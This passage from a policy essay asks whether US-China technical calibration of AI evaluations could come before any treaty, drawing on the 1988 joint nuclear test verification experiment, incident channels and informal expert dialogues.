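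### Could calibration come before a treaty?

The 1988 experiment took place 14 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty. Several proposals for AI would reverse that order. Daley wants joint technical testing before treaty positions become fixed, and MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts compare methods long before anyone discusses limits.

Starting early helps because neither side is yet under suspicion. By the time American officials chose a correction for their estimates of Soviet yields, any change to it would also have changed how guilty Moscow looked of exceeding the test limit. Two AI teams that compared methods before any limit existed could agree on the accuracy they needed without knowing which side it would favour.

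Before signing a treaty, negotiators could also choose a limit that the teams were able to measure. With trials of 150 people per group, two unbiased teams can easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance, so a limit of 10 points would produce frequent false accusations.

But without a treaty, governments have less reason to pay for the work or accept the intrusion. The United States spent about $12 million on one borehole in Kazakhstan because it had made on-site measurement a condition of ratification. The teams also knew which yields mattered because the treaty set a limit. AI evaluators would have to guess which tasks and what level of uplift a future agreement might cover, and their results could be out of date by the time anyone signed one. Talks about measurement can also go on for years when one side does not want a limit, as critics said of the talks over CORRTEX.

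The incident channel could give an early calibration a more immediate use. If Washington warned Beijing that a newly released model greatly helped beginners to make a virus, Chinese officials would need to know how the Americans had measured this and whether their tests tended to overstate the effect. The two governments would also have to agree on how much help justified a warning. That should be easier than agreeing on a treaty limit, because exceeding the warning threshold would lead to a message rather than an accusation. But nobody has said whether a worrying test result would count as an incident, and the channel may cover only accidents and attacks.

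Unofficial groups could start without waiting for that decision. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues in which American and Chinese experts from think tanks and universities discuss the dangers of AI. Some of these experts could run the same harmless tests on the same open-weight models and exchange the results. American seismologists, also working unofficially, set up their instruments in Kazakhstan in 1986, more than a year before the two governments agreed to measure anything together.
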